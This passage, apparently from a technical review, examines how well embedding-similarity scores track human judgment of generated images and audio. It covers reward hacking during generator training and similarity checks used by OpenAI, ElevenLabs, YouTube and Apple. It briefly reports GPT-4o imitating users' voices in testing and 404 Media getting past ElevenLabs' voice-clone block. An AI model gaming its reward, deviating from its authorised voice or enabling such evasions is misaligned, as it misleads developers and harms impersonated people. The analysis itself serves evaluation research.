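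The size of the feature vector didn't explain the difference. When Tailleur and colleagues reduced every encoder's vectors to 128 numbers, the correlations fell by only about 0.01. But the choice of generators may have put VGGish at a disadvantage. Eight of the nine were chosen for their good FAD scores in a competition. If the organisers computed those scores with VGGish, as was usual, the eight would have had similar VGGish scores, which makes a high correlation harder to achieve.

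In *Towards Evaluating Generative Audio* (2025), Biswas and Villemoes, two researchers at Dolby, tested embedding distances on individual recordings of compressed speech and music. They computed Fréchet and kernel distances between each recording's feature vectors and those of its uncompressed original, then compared the distances with ratings from 66 listeners in an existing test of 24 excerpts.

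| Encoder | Correlation using Fréchet distance | Correlation using kernel distance |
|---|---|---|
| CLAP, LAION's music version | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| OpenL3, a music version | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| DACe, the researchers' own audio compressor | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| CLAP, the original version | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| EnCodec, an audio compressor | 0.38 | 0.41 |

The Fréchet distance usually beat the kernel distance, even though it assumes the embeddings are Gaussian. The choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of distance, as it did in the controlled tests on images. No encoder was best for everything. LAION's music version of CLAP ranked first here and the original CLAP did poorly, but on Tailleur and colleagues' environmental sounds the original did better than LAION's versions.

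A correlation of 0.85 is high for scores of single recordings, but the task was easier than grading generated sound. The grader had the original of each recording and only had to measure the damage from compression, whereas a newly generated song has no original. Biswas and Villemoes present the test as a minimum requirement, reasoning that an encoder that fails with an original to compare against is unlikely to succeed without one.

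Speaker-similarity scores for cloned voices can conflict with listeners' judgments even on average, as they did for the XTTS generator in Francis and colleagues' study. The study compared groups of speakers, so it doesn't give an error rate for single clones.

### Limits of human judgment as the standard

A grader's agreement with people can be low because the people disagree with each other. Wang and colleagues removed the questions that most raters couldn't answer, and two raters still chose the same image only about 59% of the time. Matching one rater's verdict 60% of the time could be very good on such questions but bad on questions where nearly everyone agrees. Developers should therefore report agreement separately for the clear cases, where a grader's mistakes are hardest to excuse.

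Measured agreement also depends on how researchers turn ratings into labels. In the DreamBench++ data, a picture with ratings of 3 and 4 counts as showing the right subject, but one with ratings of 3 and 3 doesn't. A grader that gives the two pictures nearly the same score may reflect the ratings accurately, but its AUC falls if the second picture scores slightly higher.

Human preferences can also change. Koo and colleagues warn that models trained on people's votes about older generators may not work for newer ones. A threshold chosen from old votes may also stop working, because raters used to better pictures may reject likenesses they would once have accepted.

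People can't always judge by looking or listening whether an output suits its purpose. Kilgour and colleagues point out that if a program cleans up speech for a speech recogniser, it makes sense to use a measure designed for that recogniser. A recording could sound pleasant to people and still lack the consonants that the recogniser needs. Similarly, radiologists might find synthetic scans realistic even though the tumours in them are all of one type. A hospital that wants the scans for training a program to find tumours would learn more by training the program on them and testing it on real patients' scans.

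## What models learn when similarity is the reward

A benchmark scores the outputs a generator produces, while training changes the generator to produce more of what scored well. If one output in a thousand exploits a flaw in the grader, it hardly affects a benchmark average. But if that output gets the top score, training will make outputs like it more common. Researchers call this reward hacking when the score rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure.

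Choosing the highest-scoring output causes a milder version of the problem, even without training. Suppose again that a picture's score is its true quality plus a random error, and that the error has three times the standard deviation of the quality. If a developer generates 1,000 pictures and keeps the top scorer, its score will be about 10.2 quality standard deviations above average, with about 9.2 coming from error and only 1.0 from quality. The chosen picture is still better than average, so a poor score can be worth optimising a little. Training is riskier because it can lead the generator to outputs it would almost never have produced before, and high scores among those outputs may be unrelated to quality.

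### Group-relative rewards

Several of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that researchers first developed for language models. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, apply it to an image generator that starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps. The generator makes a group of pictures for the same prompt, 16 in their experiments, and a grader gives each picture a reward r. Training then converts the reward into an advantage,

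A = (r − group average) / (group standard deviation).

The update makes steps that led to above-average pictures more likely and steps that led to below-average pictures less likely. A cap limits how much one update can change these probabilities. GRPO needs only the scores, so the grader can be any program, including one that counts faces.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes small flaws in a grader important. Suppose that in a group of 16 pictures, 15 score 0.60 and one, a copy of the reference, scores 1.00. The copy's advantage is 3.87, and the others get −0.26 each. If the copy had scored 0.61, its advantage would still be 3.87. A grader whose scores all lie between 0.92 and 0.98 can therefore affect training as much as one that uses the full scale.

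### Copying the reference

Copying a photograph is the easiest way to resemble it, as Borse, Pham and colleagues (2025) found in *Ar2Can* when they trained a generator to put several specified people in one scene. One model plans a box for each face, and a second, based on the image editor Flux-Kontext, then draws the picture. Part of the reward was the ArcFace similarity between each reference face and the corresponding face in the generated picture.

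In a naive version of this reward, the grader cropped the picture at each planned box and compared the crop with the reference. The model learned to paste the reference faces into the boxes, at unnatural sizes that suited the crop. In the final version, a face detector finds faces anywhere in the picture. An algorithm then matches them to the planned positions, minimizing the total distance between faces and positions, and ArcFace compares each face with the reference for its position. This lets the model vary the size, pose and exact position of a face without losing the reward.

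| Reward for faces | Pictures with the right number of people | Face similarity (out of 100) | Predicted human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Flux-Kontext before training) | 80.7% | 14.5 | 29.2 |
| Crop at the planned box | 75.6% | 55.2 | 27.6 |
| Detect faces, then pair them | 80.1% | 60.3 | 30.9 |
| The same, starting with scenes of two or three people | 86.9% | 68.2 | 30.8 |

The naive reward almost quadrupled face similarity, so a developer who tracked only that number would have called the training a success. The problem showed up in the other two columns. The better reward also produced higher similarity, so pasting was a shortcut that the fixed crop encouraged, and the model could avoid it without losing likeness. However, the table doesn't measure copying directly, and the final reward still compares each face with the supplied photograph.

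A voice cloner can't replay its reference recording when it has to speak a new sentence, but a reward based on speaker similarity (SIM) could in principle encourage it to copy the recording's background noise. Noise affects speaker vectors as well as the voice does, so reproducing the reference's hiss could raise SIM. A developer could check for this by scoring the output against a second recording of the speaker, made in another room with another microphone.

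### Comparing with a second photograph

Image researchers already use this kind of check. *AnyPhoto* (Yuan, 2026) tests a generator on MultiID-Bench, which has two photographs per person. The generator receives one, and the grader compares the output with both. On the benchmark's single-person subset, the two real photographs of each person have an average similarity of 0.521.

The benchmark's copy-paste score is about 1 if the output is identical to the supplied photograph and about −1 if it is identical to the held-back one. The published figures fit the formula

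(θ₂ − θ₁) / θ₁₂,

where θ₁ is the angle between the output and the supplied photograph, θ₂ is the angle between the output and the held-back photograph, and θ₁₂ is the angle between the two photographs. AnyPhoto's single-person pictures had average similarities of 0.600 to the supplied photograph and 0.448 to the held-back one, which correspond to angles of 53.1 and 63.4 degrees. The two real photographs are 58.6 degrees apart, so the formula gives about 0.175. Yuan reports 0.176.

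Images from InstantID, an older face generator, had a similarity of 0.734 to the supplied photograph. That is far above the 0.521 between two real photographs of the same person, which suggests that InstantID reproduces details of the supplied photograph, such as its lighting or expression, along with the person's identity. InstantID scored 0.134 higher than AnyPhoto when compared with the supplied photograph, but only 0.016 higher when compared with the held-back one.

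A simple model shows why the held-back photograph is a safer reference. Suppose each photograph's vector has length 1 and consists of a part shared by all photographs of the person and a perpendicular part unique to that photograph. If two photographs have a similarity of 0.52, the shared part has a length of about 0.72. The table shows how three kinds of output would score.

| Output | Supplied photograph | Held-back photograph | Average over ten photographs, including the supplied one |
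|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the supplied photograph | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| New picture, as typical as a real photograph | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Picture whose vector has only the shared part | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

A copy of the supplied photograph easily outscores a good new picture when the grader compares both with that photograph, but scores no better when the grader uses a held-back one. Averaging the similarities to ten references cuts the copy's lead from 0.48 to 0.05. If the grader instead uses only the similarity to the nearest of the ten, the copy scores 1.00 again, so pooling references helps only if the grader combines the similarities in the right way.

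Even when images are graded against a held-back photograph, a generator that draws poor likenesses can score higher by copying, because a copy still scores 0.52. Yuan's results for scenes with three or four people show this effect.

| Version of AnyPhoto | Supplied photograph | Held-back photograph | Copy-paste score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to rebuild pictures from faces cut out of them | 0.836 | 0.494 | 0.518 |
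| Often given a different photograph of the person, with the pasted faces degraded | 0.278 | 0.215 | 0.071 |
| The same, with a reward for face similarity | 0.587 | 0.424 | 0.186 |

The first version copied heavily even though its training included no similarity reward. The faces it received came from the pictures it had to rebuild, so copying them was the easiest solution. When Yuan asked for a line drawing, the face still looked like a pasted photograph. This version also had the highest similarity to the held-back photograph, so a developer needs to check the copy-paste score as well as that similarity. The copy-paste score isn't enough on its own, because a picture that resembles neither photograph scores close to 0.

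To reduce copying, Yuan swapped the supplied face for another photograph of the same person, in up to half of cases by the end of training, and degraded the pasted faces with blur and colour changes. This nearly eliminated copying but also removed most of the likeness. Adding a penalty for low ArcFace similarity restored much of the likeness and brought back only a little copying. A plain similarity reward can therefore be useful once other parts of the training have made copying difficult. The experiment didn't separate the effects of swapping photographs and degrading the pasted faces.

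Borse and colleagues also tested their final system against second photographs. Of the five systems they compared, it had the highest similarity to both the supplied photograph (0.543) and the second one (0.365). It also had the largest gap between the two, at 0.178, compared with 0.163 for the next system. The final reward improved real likeness, but some of the gain in similarity may be specific to the supplied photograph.

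### Ranking an output among lookalikes

A similarity test can also be made stricter by requiring an output to resemble the right individual more than it resembles similar ones. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (Kilrain, Carlyn and colleagues, 2025) uses a generated picture of an animal to search a gallery of real photographs. Each gallery has ten subjects, such as ten zebras, with about ten photographs of each. None of these photographs were given to the generator.

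The search ranks the gallery by similarity to the generated picture. The score is the mean average precision, which is high when photographs of the right individual come first. If the gallery had only two photographs of the right zebra, ranked first and fourth, the precision would be 1/1 at the first photograph and 2/4 at the second, for an average of 0.75.

This method reveals errors that ordinary similarity misses. Real photographs of the same animal had an average CLIP similarity of 0.925 but a ranking score of only 0.485, because CLIP also gave high similarities to other animals of the species. MiewID, a network specialised in recognising individual animals, raised the ranking score for real photographs to about 0.80. Pictures from seven image generators averaged only about 0.35 with MiewID, so most had lost some of the markings that identify the animal.

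The ranking does not penalise copying, however. Kilrain and colleagues found that a generator could earn an almost perfect score by pasting the animal from its reference into the new picture, because a pasted zebra has exactly the right stripes. Adding more lookalikes to the gallery makes it harder for the wrong zebra to pass, but doesn't lower the score of a copy. They didn't train a generator on this score, and they recommend using it alongside a check that the picture follows the prompt. A developer who used the score as a reward would need that check even more.

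### Training on the Fréchet distance

A set-level reward gives a model no direct benefit for copying any one reference, because it depends only on the statistics of the whole set. For years, researchers used FID to evaluate finished image generators but rarely to train them. A reliable FID requires far more images than the thousand or so that a training step usually handles.

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, found a way around this. At each step, their generator produces 1,024 images, and an encoder computes their feature vectors. The program then updates running estimates of the statistics that FID needs:

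new estimate = 0.999 × old estimate + 0.001 × value for the current batch.

The program computes the Fréchet distance from these running estimates, so the distance reflects far more than 1,024 images. The program then calculates how changes to the current batch would lower the distance and adjusts the generator accordingly. Training follows the slope of the score directly instead of trying out a group of pictures, so it isn't reinforcement learning. At this stage, the generator receives only the means and covariances of the real photographs' features, not the photographs themselves.

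The running estimates were essential. When Yang and colleagues used only the current batch, the FID of a small generator called pMF-B worsened from 3.31 to 3.84. With the running estimates, it fell to 0.81 instead. The FID of the largest generator in the same family, which produces each image in a single step, fell from 2.29 to 0.72.

Real photographs from the ImageNet validation set have an FID of 1.68 against the training photographs, which is much worse than the generator's score. Both scores come from 50,000 images, so sample size doesn't explain the gap. A generated picture can't be more realistic than a real photograph, so the generator's lower score shows that it matched the statistics FID measures more closely than real photographs do.

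### Six encoders and a held-out one

To get a broader measure, Yang and colleagues computed the Fréchet distance with six encoders. Raw distances from different encoders have very different scales, so they divided each one by the distance for real photographs:

ratio = distance(generated images, training photographs) / distance(validation photographs, training photographs).

Real validation photographs score 1 by definition, and a ratio of 2 means the generated images have twice the Fréchet distance of the real ones. The final measure is the average of the six ratios, one for each encoder: Inception, CLIP, DINOv2, ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network), MAE (which learns to fill in hidden parts of pictures) and SigLIP2 (which, like CLIP, learns from pictures and text).

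Yang and colleagues then trained copies of pMF-B with different encoders in the reward. None of the versions in the table trained on CLIP.

| Encoders in the reward | FID | CLIP ratio | Average of six ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
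| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on Inception reduced the generator's Inception ratio by 76%, from 1.98 to 0.48, but its CLIP ratio by only 10%, so most of the apparent progress was specific to the encoder in the reward. Training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP2 worsened FID but improved the average ratio. Yang and colleagues judged that these versions produced objects with better structure than the Inception version did, despite having FIDs six to ten times as high. They published sample pictures as evidence but no votes comparing these versions.

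Seventeen people judged the generators trained with three encoders by comparing grids of nine pictures, and cast 2,929 valid votes. They preferred the trained generators to their starting versions in all three families. However, they preferred real photographs to even the best generator, although the generator had a lower, and therefore better, FID (0.77, against 1.68 for the photographs).

The six-encoder average is a better guide, but it has two weaknesses. SigLIP2 and CLIP, which are trained on similar tasks, account for two thirds of the starting generator's total, so the average mostly reflects what those two encoders respond to. The final version was also trained directly on three of the six encoders. Its average ratio on those three fell by 79%, from 15.6 to 3.3. On the other three (ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP), it fell by 57%, from 11.8 to 5.1. The 57% drop is a fairer estimate of how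 much the images improved.

A held-out encoder can separate general progress from gains that appear only in the scores of the encoders used in the reward. It works best if it differs from those encoders. CLIP is a stricter test of a model trained on Inception than of one trained on SigLIP2, because CLIP and SigLIP2 are likely to miss many of the same faults. A held-out encoder also gradually becomes less useful if a developer keeps choosing the version that scores best on it, because that choice is itself a form of optimisation.

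Training on the SigLIP2, Inception and MAE encoders together gave a better CLIP ratio than training on any one of them, and kept FID almost as low as training on Inception alone. An image must then match the references in several feature spaces at once, which leaves fewer ways to raise the score without improving the image. Yang and colleagues still believe that some visible faults are missed by every encoder they tried.

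### Why optimising the distance also improved the images

These results are a reason for caution about FID, but also evidence that training on a similarity score can work. Voters preferred the trained generators, and scores from encoders not used in the reward improved too. In contrast, Chen's optimised noise images reached a good FID but still looked like noise.

The difference probably arose because Chen's optimiser could move further from realistic pictures. It could change any pixel, whereas Yang and colleagues made small adjustments to a generator that already drew recognisable objects. Near that starting point, many changes that lower the distance also make the pictures better.

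Their stress test supports this explanation. They trained pMF-B with a learning rate 100 times higher, so that each update changed the generator much more. They also rewarded its Inception Score, which rises when Inception classifies the pictures confidently and finds many different classes. The generator reached an Inception Score of 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, and its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09. But its pictures had unnatural colours and obvious defects, and its average ratio over six encoders rose from 13.70 to 50.66. A developer who checked only the two Inception-based scores would have seen both improve. The test changed the reward as well as the learning rate, so it doesn't show how much damage either did alone.

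The result for a larger generator, JiT-H, was more ambiguous. Training on Inception lowered its FID from 1.97 to 0.72 but raised its average ratio from 7.66 to 10.18. However, the training also converted JiT-H from a generator that refines each picture over 50 steps into one that produces it in a single step, and some loss of quality might be acceptable for that speed. The conversion is hard: a smaller JiT model run in one step without further training had an FID of 291.59. With three encoders in the reward, JiT-H reached an FID of 0.75 and an average ratio of 2.65, so the one-step model could improve on both measures.

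### A judge that keeps learning

A fixed grader has the same weaknesses throughout training. Mao and colleagues instead keep updating theirs as the generator learns. They leave the DINOv2 encoder unchanged but add a small classifier that learns to distinguish reference images from generated ones. The more a generated image resembles the references to the classifier, the higher the reward. The classifier is updated ten times for every generator update. If the generator starts to exploit the grader by oversaturating colours, for example, the classifier can learn to treat oversaturation as a sign that an image is generated and penalise it.

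The classifier uses DINOv2's vector for the whole picture and its vectors for randomly chosen patches, so it can also respond to local texture. It can't respond to anything that DINOv2's features omit, because the encoder doesn't change.

Mao and colleagues compared this method with ordinary GRPO that used DINO similarity to reference images as its reward, starting both from Stable Diffusion 3. Human experts chose pictures from the model trained with the retrained judge in 66.3% of comparisons for quality and 75.2% for aesthetics. Each comparison used 100 prompts, with three experts per prompt. Even if the three experts had always agreed, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, so the lead is unlikely to be chance.

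The complete new method beat this use of plain similarity, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from retraining the judge, because the new method also replaced similarity with a classifier and added the patch vectors. Isolating the effect of retraining would require testing the same classifier without further updates. The experts also didn't compare the similarity-trained generator directly with the original Stable Diffusion 3, so we can't tell from their votes whether plain similarity made the pictures better or worse. Pictures from the generator trained with the retrained judge won 72.4% of aesthetic comparisons against the original and 75.2% against plain similarity. The closeness of these figures hints that plain similarity had done little for aesthetics, but the comparison is indirect.

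In another experiment in the same paper, however, plain similarity helped to stop a generator from hacking a different reward. Rewarding a generator for legible text makes its pictures less attractive, so Mao and colleagues added CLIP similarity to a reference image as a second reward. Text accuracy stayed at 0.91, the same as with the text reward alone, and experts preferred the new pictures' aesthetics in 85.3% of comparisons.

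Unlike most similarity graders, the retrained judge rewards a picture for looking as if it belongs with the references, without comparing it with any particular one. It could help make a picture of a dog look better, but it couldn't be used to check whether the picture showed the customer's dog. Its standard also comes entirely from the references, most of which came from another generator, Qwen-Image. When Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as references, the generator learned to draw in an anime style. It could learn a consistent flaw in the references in the same way.

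### Limiting drift from the starting model

A common defence against reward hacking is to penalise the generator for moving too far from its starting version. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the generator's choices have changed. Training then maximises

reward − β × KL divergence,

where a larger β keeps the generator closer to its starting point.

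Mao and colleagues tested this penalty with two other rewards: PickScore, a model that predicts which pictures people will prefer, and the accuracy of text in the picture.

| Training | PickScore | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 3) | 21.70 | 0.58 |
| GRPO without the penalty | 22.82 | 0.91 |
| GRPO with the penalty | 21.84 | 0.80 |
| Mao and colleagues' method | 22.78 | 0.91 |

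With the penalty, the generator kept two thirds of the improvement in text accuracy but only an eighth of the improvement in PickScore. Mao and colleagues report that the pictures also looked worse than those from their own method. They explain that too large a β blocks useful learning and too small a β doesn't prevent hacking. Their comparison is only a partial test of drift limits, because it gives one result per reward and neither reward measured similarity to a reference.

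Drift limits may also be weak against copying, because they penalise how much the generator's behaviour changes, regardless of whether the change is good. An image editor such as Flux-Kontext can already reproduce parts of the pictures it receives, so it may need to change very little to start pasting faces. Learning to draw the same person from a new angle could require a larger change and incur a larger penalty.

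### Reward hacking without references

Reward hacking isn't specific to similarity graders. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with rewards that don't compare its pictures with a reference library. One is the human-preference model HPS. Another uses an object detector to check that a picture contains what the prompt asked for, and a third uses a vision-language model to judge whether the picture matches the prompt.

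HPS led to oversaturated colours, while the other two rewards led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. All three rewards allowed structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Combining HPS with the object detector made the improvements more balanced, but the structural errors remained.

To find out why, Hong and colleagues built 202 pairs of pictures in which one had visible defects and the other didn't. HPS gave the clean picture the higher score in only 53% of pairs, about the same as guessing. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. Adding the two rewards couldn't solve the problem, because neither reliably detected the defects. Likewise, using several encoders in a grader helps only if at least one of them responds to the fault.

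The researchers then added a reward aimed directly at the defects. They asked a vision-language model whether a picture contained unrealistic artefacts, using about 200 example pictures to refine the wording of the question. The resulting reward scored the clean picture higher in about 80% of pairs. Adding it to HPS raised the smaller Janus-Pro model's realism score on the WISE benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. GPT-4o, another automatic judge, assigned those scores, so they don't measure agreement with people.

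On the same benchmark, training with HPS alone raised the smaller Janus-Pro model's realism from 0.36 to 0.45 but lowered the larger model's from 0.55 to 0.47. The reward favoured vivid colours, which may have hurt the larger model because its images were more realistic to begin with. If so, a reward that helps a weak generator could harm a stronger one, and a developer would need to repeat the tests after switching to a better model.

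## Similarity checks in deployed systems

Companies that check the outputs of deployed systems rarely publish enough for outsiders to work out how often the checks are wrong. Some describe a comparison with stored references, but others mention only a "filter" or a "classifier", which could work in many ways. Nearly all the published figures come from the companies themselves.

### Checking for an approved voice

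OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives error rates for a check that the model is speaking in the required voice. GPT-4o talks to users in one of several preset voices, which OpenAI created with voice actors. During testing, the model occasionally imitated the user's voice instead. OpenAI therefore trained it to keep to the presets and added a separate check, which runs while the model is speaking and blocks the output if the speaker doesn't match the chosen preset.

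In OpenAI's tests, the check caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice (a recall of 1.0). Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so 4% to 5% of its alarms were false.

These are internal results, and the system card doesn't give the number of test cases or define a "meaningful" departure. The cases included other preset voices, clips in which the model had picked up a voice from its prompt, and recordings of people. Even if the check caught all of 300 departures, its true miss rate could still be about 1%. The precision depends on how common departures were in the test. If half the cases were departures, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the check flagged about 4% of the cases with the right voice. At that rate, most of its alarms in ordinary use would be false, because departures are rare there. OpenAI acknowledges that the check may disconnect more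 non-English conversations than necessary.

OpenAI calls the check a classifier but doesn't explain how it compares voices. It might compare a speaker vector with a stored vector for the preset, as SIM does, or it might be a network trained to recognise the presets directly. If OpenAI added a new voice, a similarity grader would need only a new reference and perhaps a new threshold, while a network trained on the presets might need retraining.

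Later model cards for audio don't always give this much detail. Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* (2026), the card for a music generator, lists safety filtering and watermarking among the model's safeguards but gives no error rates for either.

### Sky and Scarlett Johansson

Even a perfect check that an output matches the approved voice can't show whether the company should have approved that voice. In May 2024, OpenAI withdrew Sky, a preset ChatGPT voice, after listeners compared it to the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had turned down an offer to voice the product. OpenAI said Sky was the natural voice of a different actress.

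The American broadcaster NPR commissioned a speech laboratory at Arizona State University to compare Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses, using several AI models. Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98% of the other actresses' voices were. But the models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as even closer. The researchers concluded that Sky and Johansson sounded similar but were probably not the same voice.

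Johansson's rank above 98% of 600 people means that about 12 were at least as close to Sky as she was. If the same share held among 50,000 actresses, about 1,000 would be. The percentile also doesn't show how close any of them were, since somebody would rank first even if nobody in the pool sounded much like Sky. The researchers tested Johansson because listeners had already noticed a likeness, so her high rank is unsurprising and mainly confirms that the models responded to something listeners had heard.

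A better test of identity would compare Sky's similarity to Johansson with the similarity between separate recordings of Johansson. If Sky were much less similar to her than her own recordings are to each other, it would probably not be a direct clone of her. The results for Hathaway and Russell also count against a direct clone, because a good speaker encoder should usually rank the person behind a clone first. They are weaker evidence against a blend of several voices, because a blend might be closer to someone else's voice than to any of its sources.

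A similarity score cannot show how a resemblance came about. OpenAI's recordings of an actress would be the same whether it hired her because she sounded like Johansson or for unrelated reasons.

### Blocking cloned voices

ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning, tries to stop customers from cloning certain people. According to its *What are No-Go Voices?*, the safeguard restricts clones that "approximate the voices of prominent public figures". The company says in *An update on our preparation for elections* that it blocks the voices of hundreds of people, including election candidates, officials and celebrities.

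ElevenLabs chooses the list itself. The word "approximate" suggests a comparison with stored voices, but in explaining the safeguard the company gives no method, threshold or error rate, and doesn't say how a customer whose natural voice resembles a listed person's could contest a block. People who aren't on the list depend on other protections, such as the verification ElevenLabs requires for its professional cloning tool.

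The news site 404 Media got past the block and cloned Joe Biden's voice, so such safeguards can't be relied on to stop someone determined to evade them.

### Finding faces and voices on YouTube

YouTube's likeness detection looks for AI-generated or altered videos of people who have enrolled. YouTube asks each person for a government ID and a short video of their face, and builds a template from that video and from images of the person on their own channel. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) describes the template as a mathematical representation of the face, not a stored photograph. Checking videos against this template amounts to comparing embeddings, although YouTube's help page doesn't name the encoder or give a threshold or an error rate.

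YouTube scans each new upload once and, according to Rijo, doesn't scan older videos. A fake that appeared before its subject enrolled can therefore stay undetected. YouTube also scans the faces of people who haven't enrolled, but it can't identify them and discards the data immediately.

The system has to determine whether the face belongs to an enrolled person and whether AI generated or altered it. YouTube warns that the results may include genuine footage, such as a clip copied by another channel. In that case the face match is correct, but the video isn't a fake. A better face encoder wouldn't prevent this error, because a good encoder should give real and synthetic pictures of the same person similar vectors.

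Each match goes into a queue for the enrolled person, who can request removal on privacy or copyright grounds or leave the video up. YouTube then considers whether the content is realistic, whether it identifies the person uniquely, and whether it is parody or has public interest value. At this stage, a false match wastes a reviewer's time but doesn't remove anything. False matches could do more harm from August 2026, when, Rijo reports, YouTube began letting matches become "likeness claims", which can block a video completely.

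YouTube has also been adding voice matching, which Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, describes as an extra layer intended to make matches more accurate. How much it helps depends on how YouTube combines the face and voice scores. Requiring both to match would reduce false matches but miss a fake that paired the person's face with somebody else's voice. Accepting either match would catch that fake but produce more false matches.

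In December 2026, YouTube began introducing a tool for matching singing voices. The artist decides whether to request removal of a matching song or leave it up (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). The Los Angeles Times' *How recording artists are combating deepfakes on YouTube* (2026) adds that artists give their consent through participating record labels. Voices are harder to match in songs than in speech because instruments overlap with the voice and a singer's pitch varies more.

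The same article includes figures from companies that search for imitations. Sony Music had requested the removal of more than 260,000 AI-generated tracks by the end of September 2026, almost double its figure in March. Vermillio, which protects more than 5,000 recording artists, said it had removed 52,000 vocal deepfakes in 30 days, or about ten per artist. These figures measure the volume of work but not its accuracy, since removals would rise with more imitations, better detection, or more false matches.

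### Matching generated music

Water & Music's *How music AI content and copyright detection actually works* contrasts two ways of checking music. Pex, a content-identification company, proposed grading similarity by comparing voices with a database of voice fingerprints. The streaming service Deezer ran 25,000 real songs through AI music generators and trained a network to spot the flaws this left in their spectrograms. Deezer's network doesn't compare a song with protected work, so it can flag an AI-generated song that imitates nobody but can't tell whose voice a song imitates.

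When Google released Lyria 3 in its Gemini app, it said it had "filters in place to check outputs against existing content" (9to5Google, 2026). Google conceded that the approach might not be foolproof and invited people to report violations of their rights. Google Cloud's *Lyria* documentation calls one of the safeguards "recitation checking" and lists separate checks for "artist intent". The Lyria 3 model card doesn't explain how the comparison works, what the reference library contains or how similar a new song may be to an existing one.

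A check on the prompt can't replace a check on the output. According to The Next Web's *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user*, Lyria 3.5 blocks requests for specific artists' voices and for copyrighted lyrics. The article also covers a Munich court's July 2026 ruling against the music generator Suno, over works its model had memorised and outputs that infringed copyright. A model that has memorised a song could reproduce part of it for a user who asked only for a slow piano ballad. OpenAI avoided the problem in GPT-4o by blocking outputs that contained music. That approach needs no reference library, but it also blocks original tunes.

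The music generator Udio uses a reference library in the opposite way, with its own songs as the references. Under a partnership that Audible Magic (2025) announced, the content-identification company fingerprints each track when Udio generates it and stores the fingerprint. Streaming services and distributors can then recognise the track if somebody uploads it (Music Business Worldwide, *Udio and Audible Magic team up to tackle rights management*). A match is strong evidence that a track came from Udio, but a track with no match isn't necessarily human-made, because it could have come from another generator.

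Audible Magic is unusually open about which audio features it uses. It matches recordings using MFCCs and has a separate product for cover versions that compares melody, harmony, structure and lyrics. A separate product makes sense because MFCCs lose most of the pitch information needed to recognize a melody in a new performance.

### Contesting a wrong match

People affected by a wrong match need a way to overturn it, and YouTube documents its procedures in some detail. Its older system, Content ID, compares uploads with works that copyright owners have registered. YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims* explains that a match can generate a claim automatically. The owner's settings then determine whether YouTube blocks the video, runs advertisements on it or only tracks its views.

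The owner is also the first to review an uploader's dispute and has up to 30 days to respond, according to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*. If the owner rejects the dispute, the uploader can appeal, and YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim* sets a seven-day limit for the owner's response. An uploader whose video is blocked can skip the dispute and appeal directly.

Likeness claims have their own procedure. PPC Land, a marketing news site, lists four grounds for dispute that YouTube announced in August 2026.

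| Ground for dispute | What the uploader is contesting |
|---|---|
| The claimed person doesn't appear | The match itself |
| AI didn't generate or alter the content | The finding that the video is synthetic |
| The person gave explicit consent | The lack of permission |
| Parody, satire or public interest | The application of the rule |

A more accurate face or voice encoder would mainly reduce disputes over whether the person appears. Disputes over consent and parody would remain even with a perfect grader, because they don't depend on similarity. According to PPC Land, YouTube didn't disclose in its announcement how many disputes succeed or whether a person reviews every one. A likeness claim doesn't put a strike on the uploader's channel, but unlike some copyright claims, it can't be settled by sharing advertising revenue.

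Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), which draws on reporting by 404 Media, describes an October 2026 dispute in which a company called Media Nov Records claimed to own musician Samantha Shokin's five-year-old recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. YouTube removed the video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both of her appeals. Media Nov dropped the claim within minutes of receiving a reporter's email.

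The account doesn't show that a similarity match triggered the claim, so it isn't evidence of a faulty encoder. The problem appears to have been a false claim of ownership, which better matching would not have corrected. If someone registers a recording they don't own, even a perfect grader will match it to the rightful owner's copy.

### Apple's photo-scanning plan

Apple described a similarity grader in much more detail but never deployed it. In August 2021, the company announced that it would check users' photographs for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. The system was meant for photographs, not AI outputs, but it had the same parts as the systems above.

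Apple's encoder, NeuralHash, used a convolutional network to turn each photograph into a feature vector. It then divided the feature space with 96 planes and recorded which side of each plane the vector fell on. This gave a hash of 96 bits, and two images matched only if every bit agreed. If the planes pass through the origin at random angles, two vectors that are θ degrees apart agree on all 96 bits with probability

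(1 − θ/180)⁹⁶.

That is about 59% for vectors 1 degree apart, 7% at 5 degrees and 0.4% at 10 degrees. Adding planes has much the same effect as raising a similarity threshold.

Apple planned to include in the reference library only hashes supplied by at least two child-safety organisations in different countries. It would not have learned of any matches until an account had about 30. Its staff would then have reviewed the matching images, and the user could have appealed if Apple closed the account.

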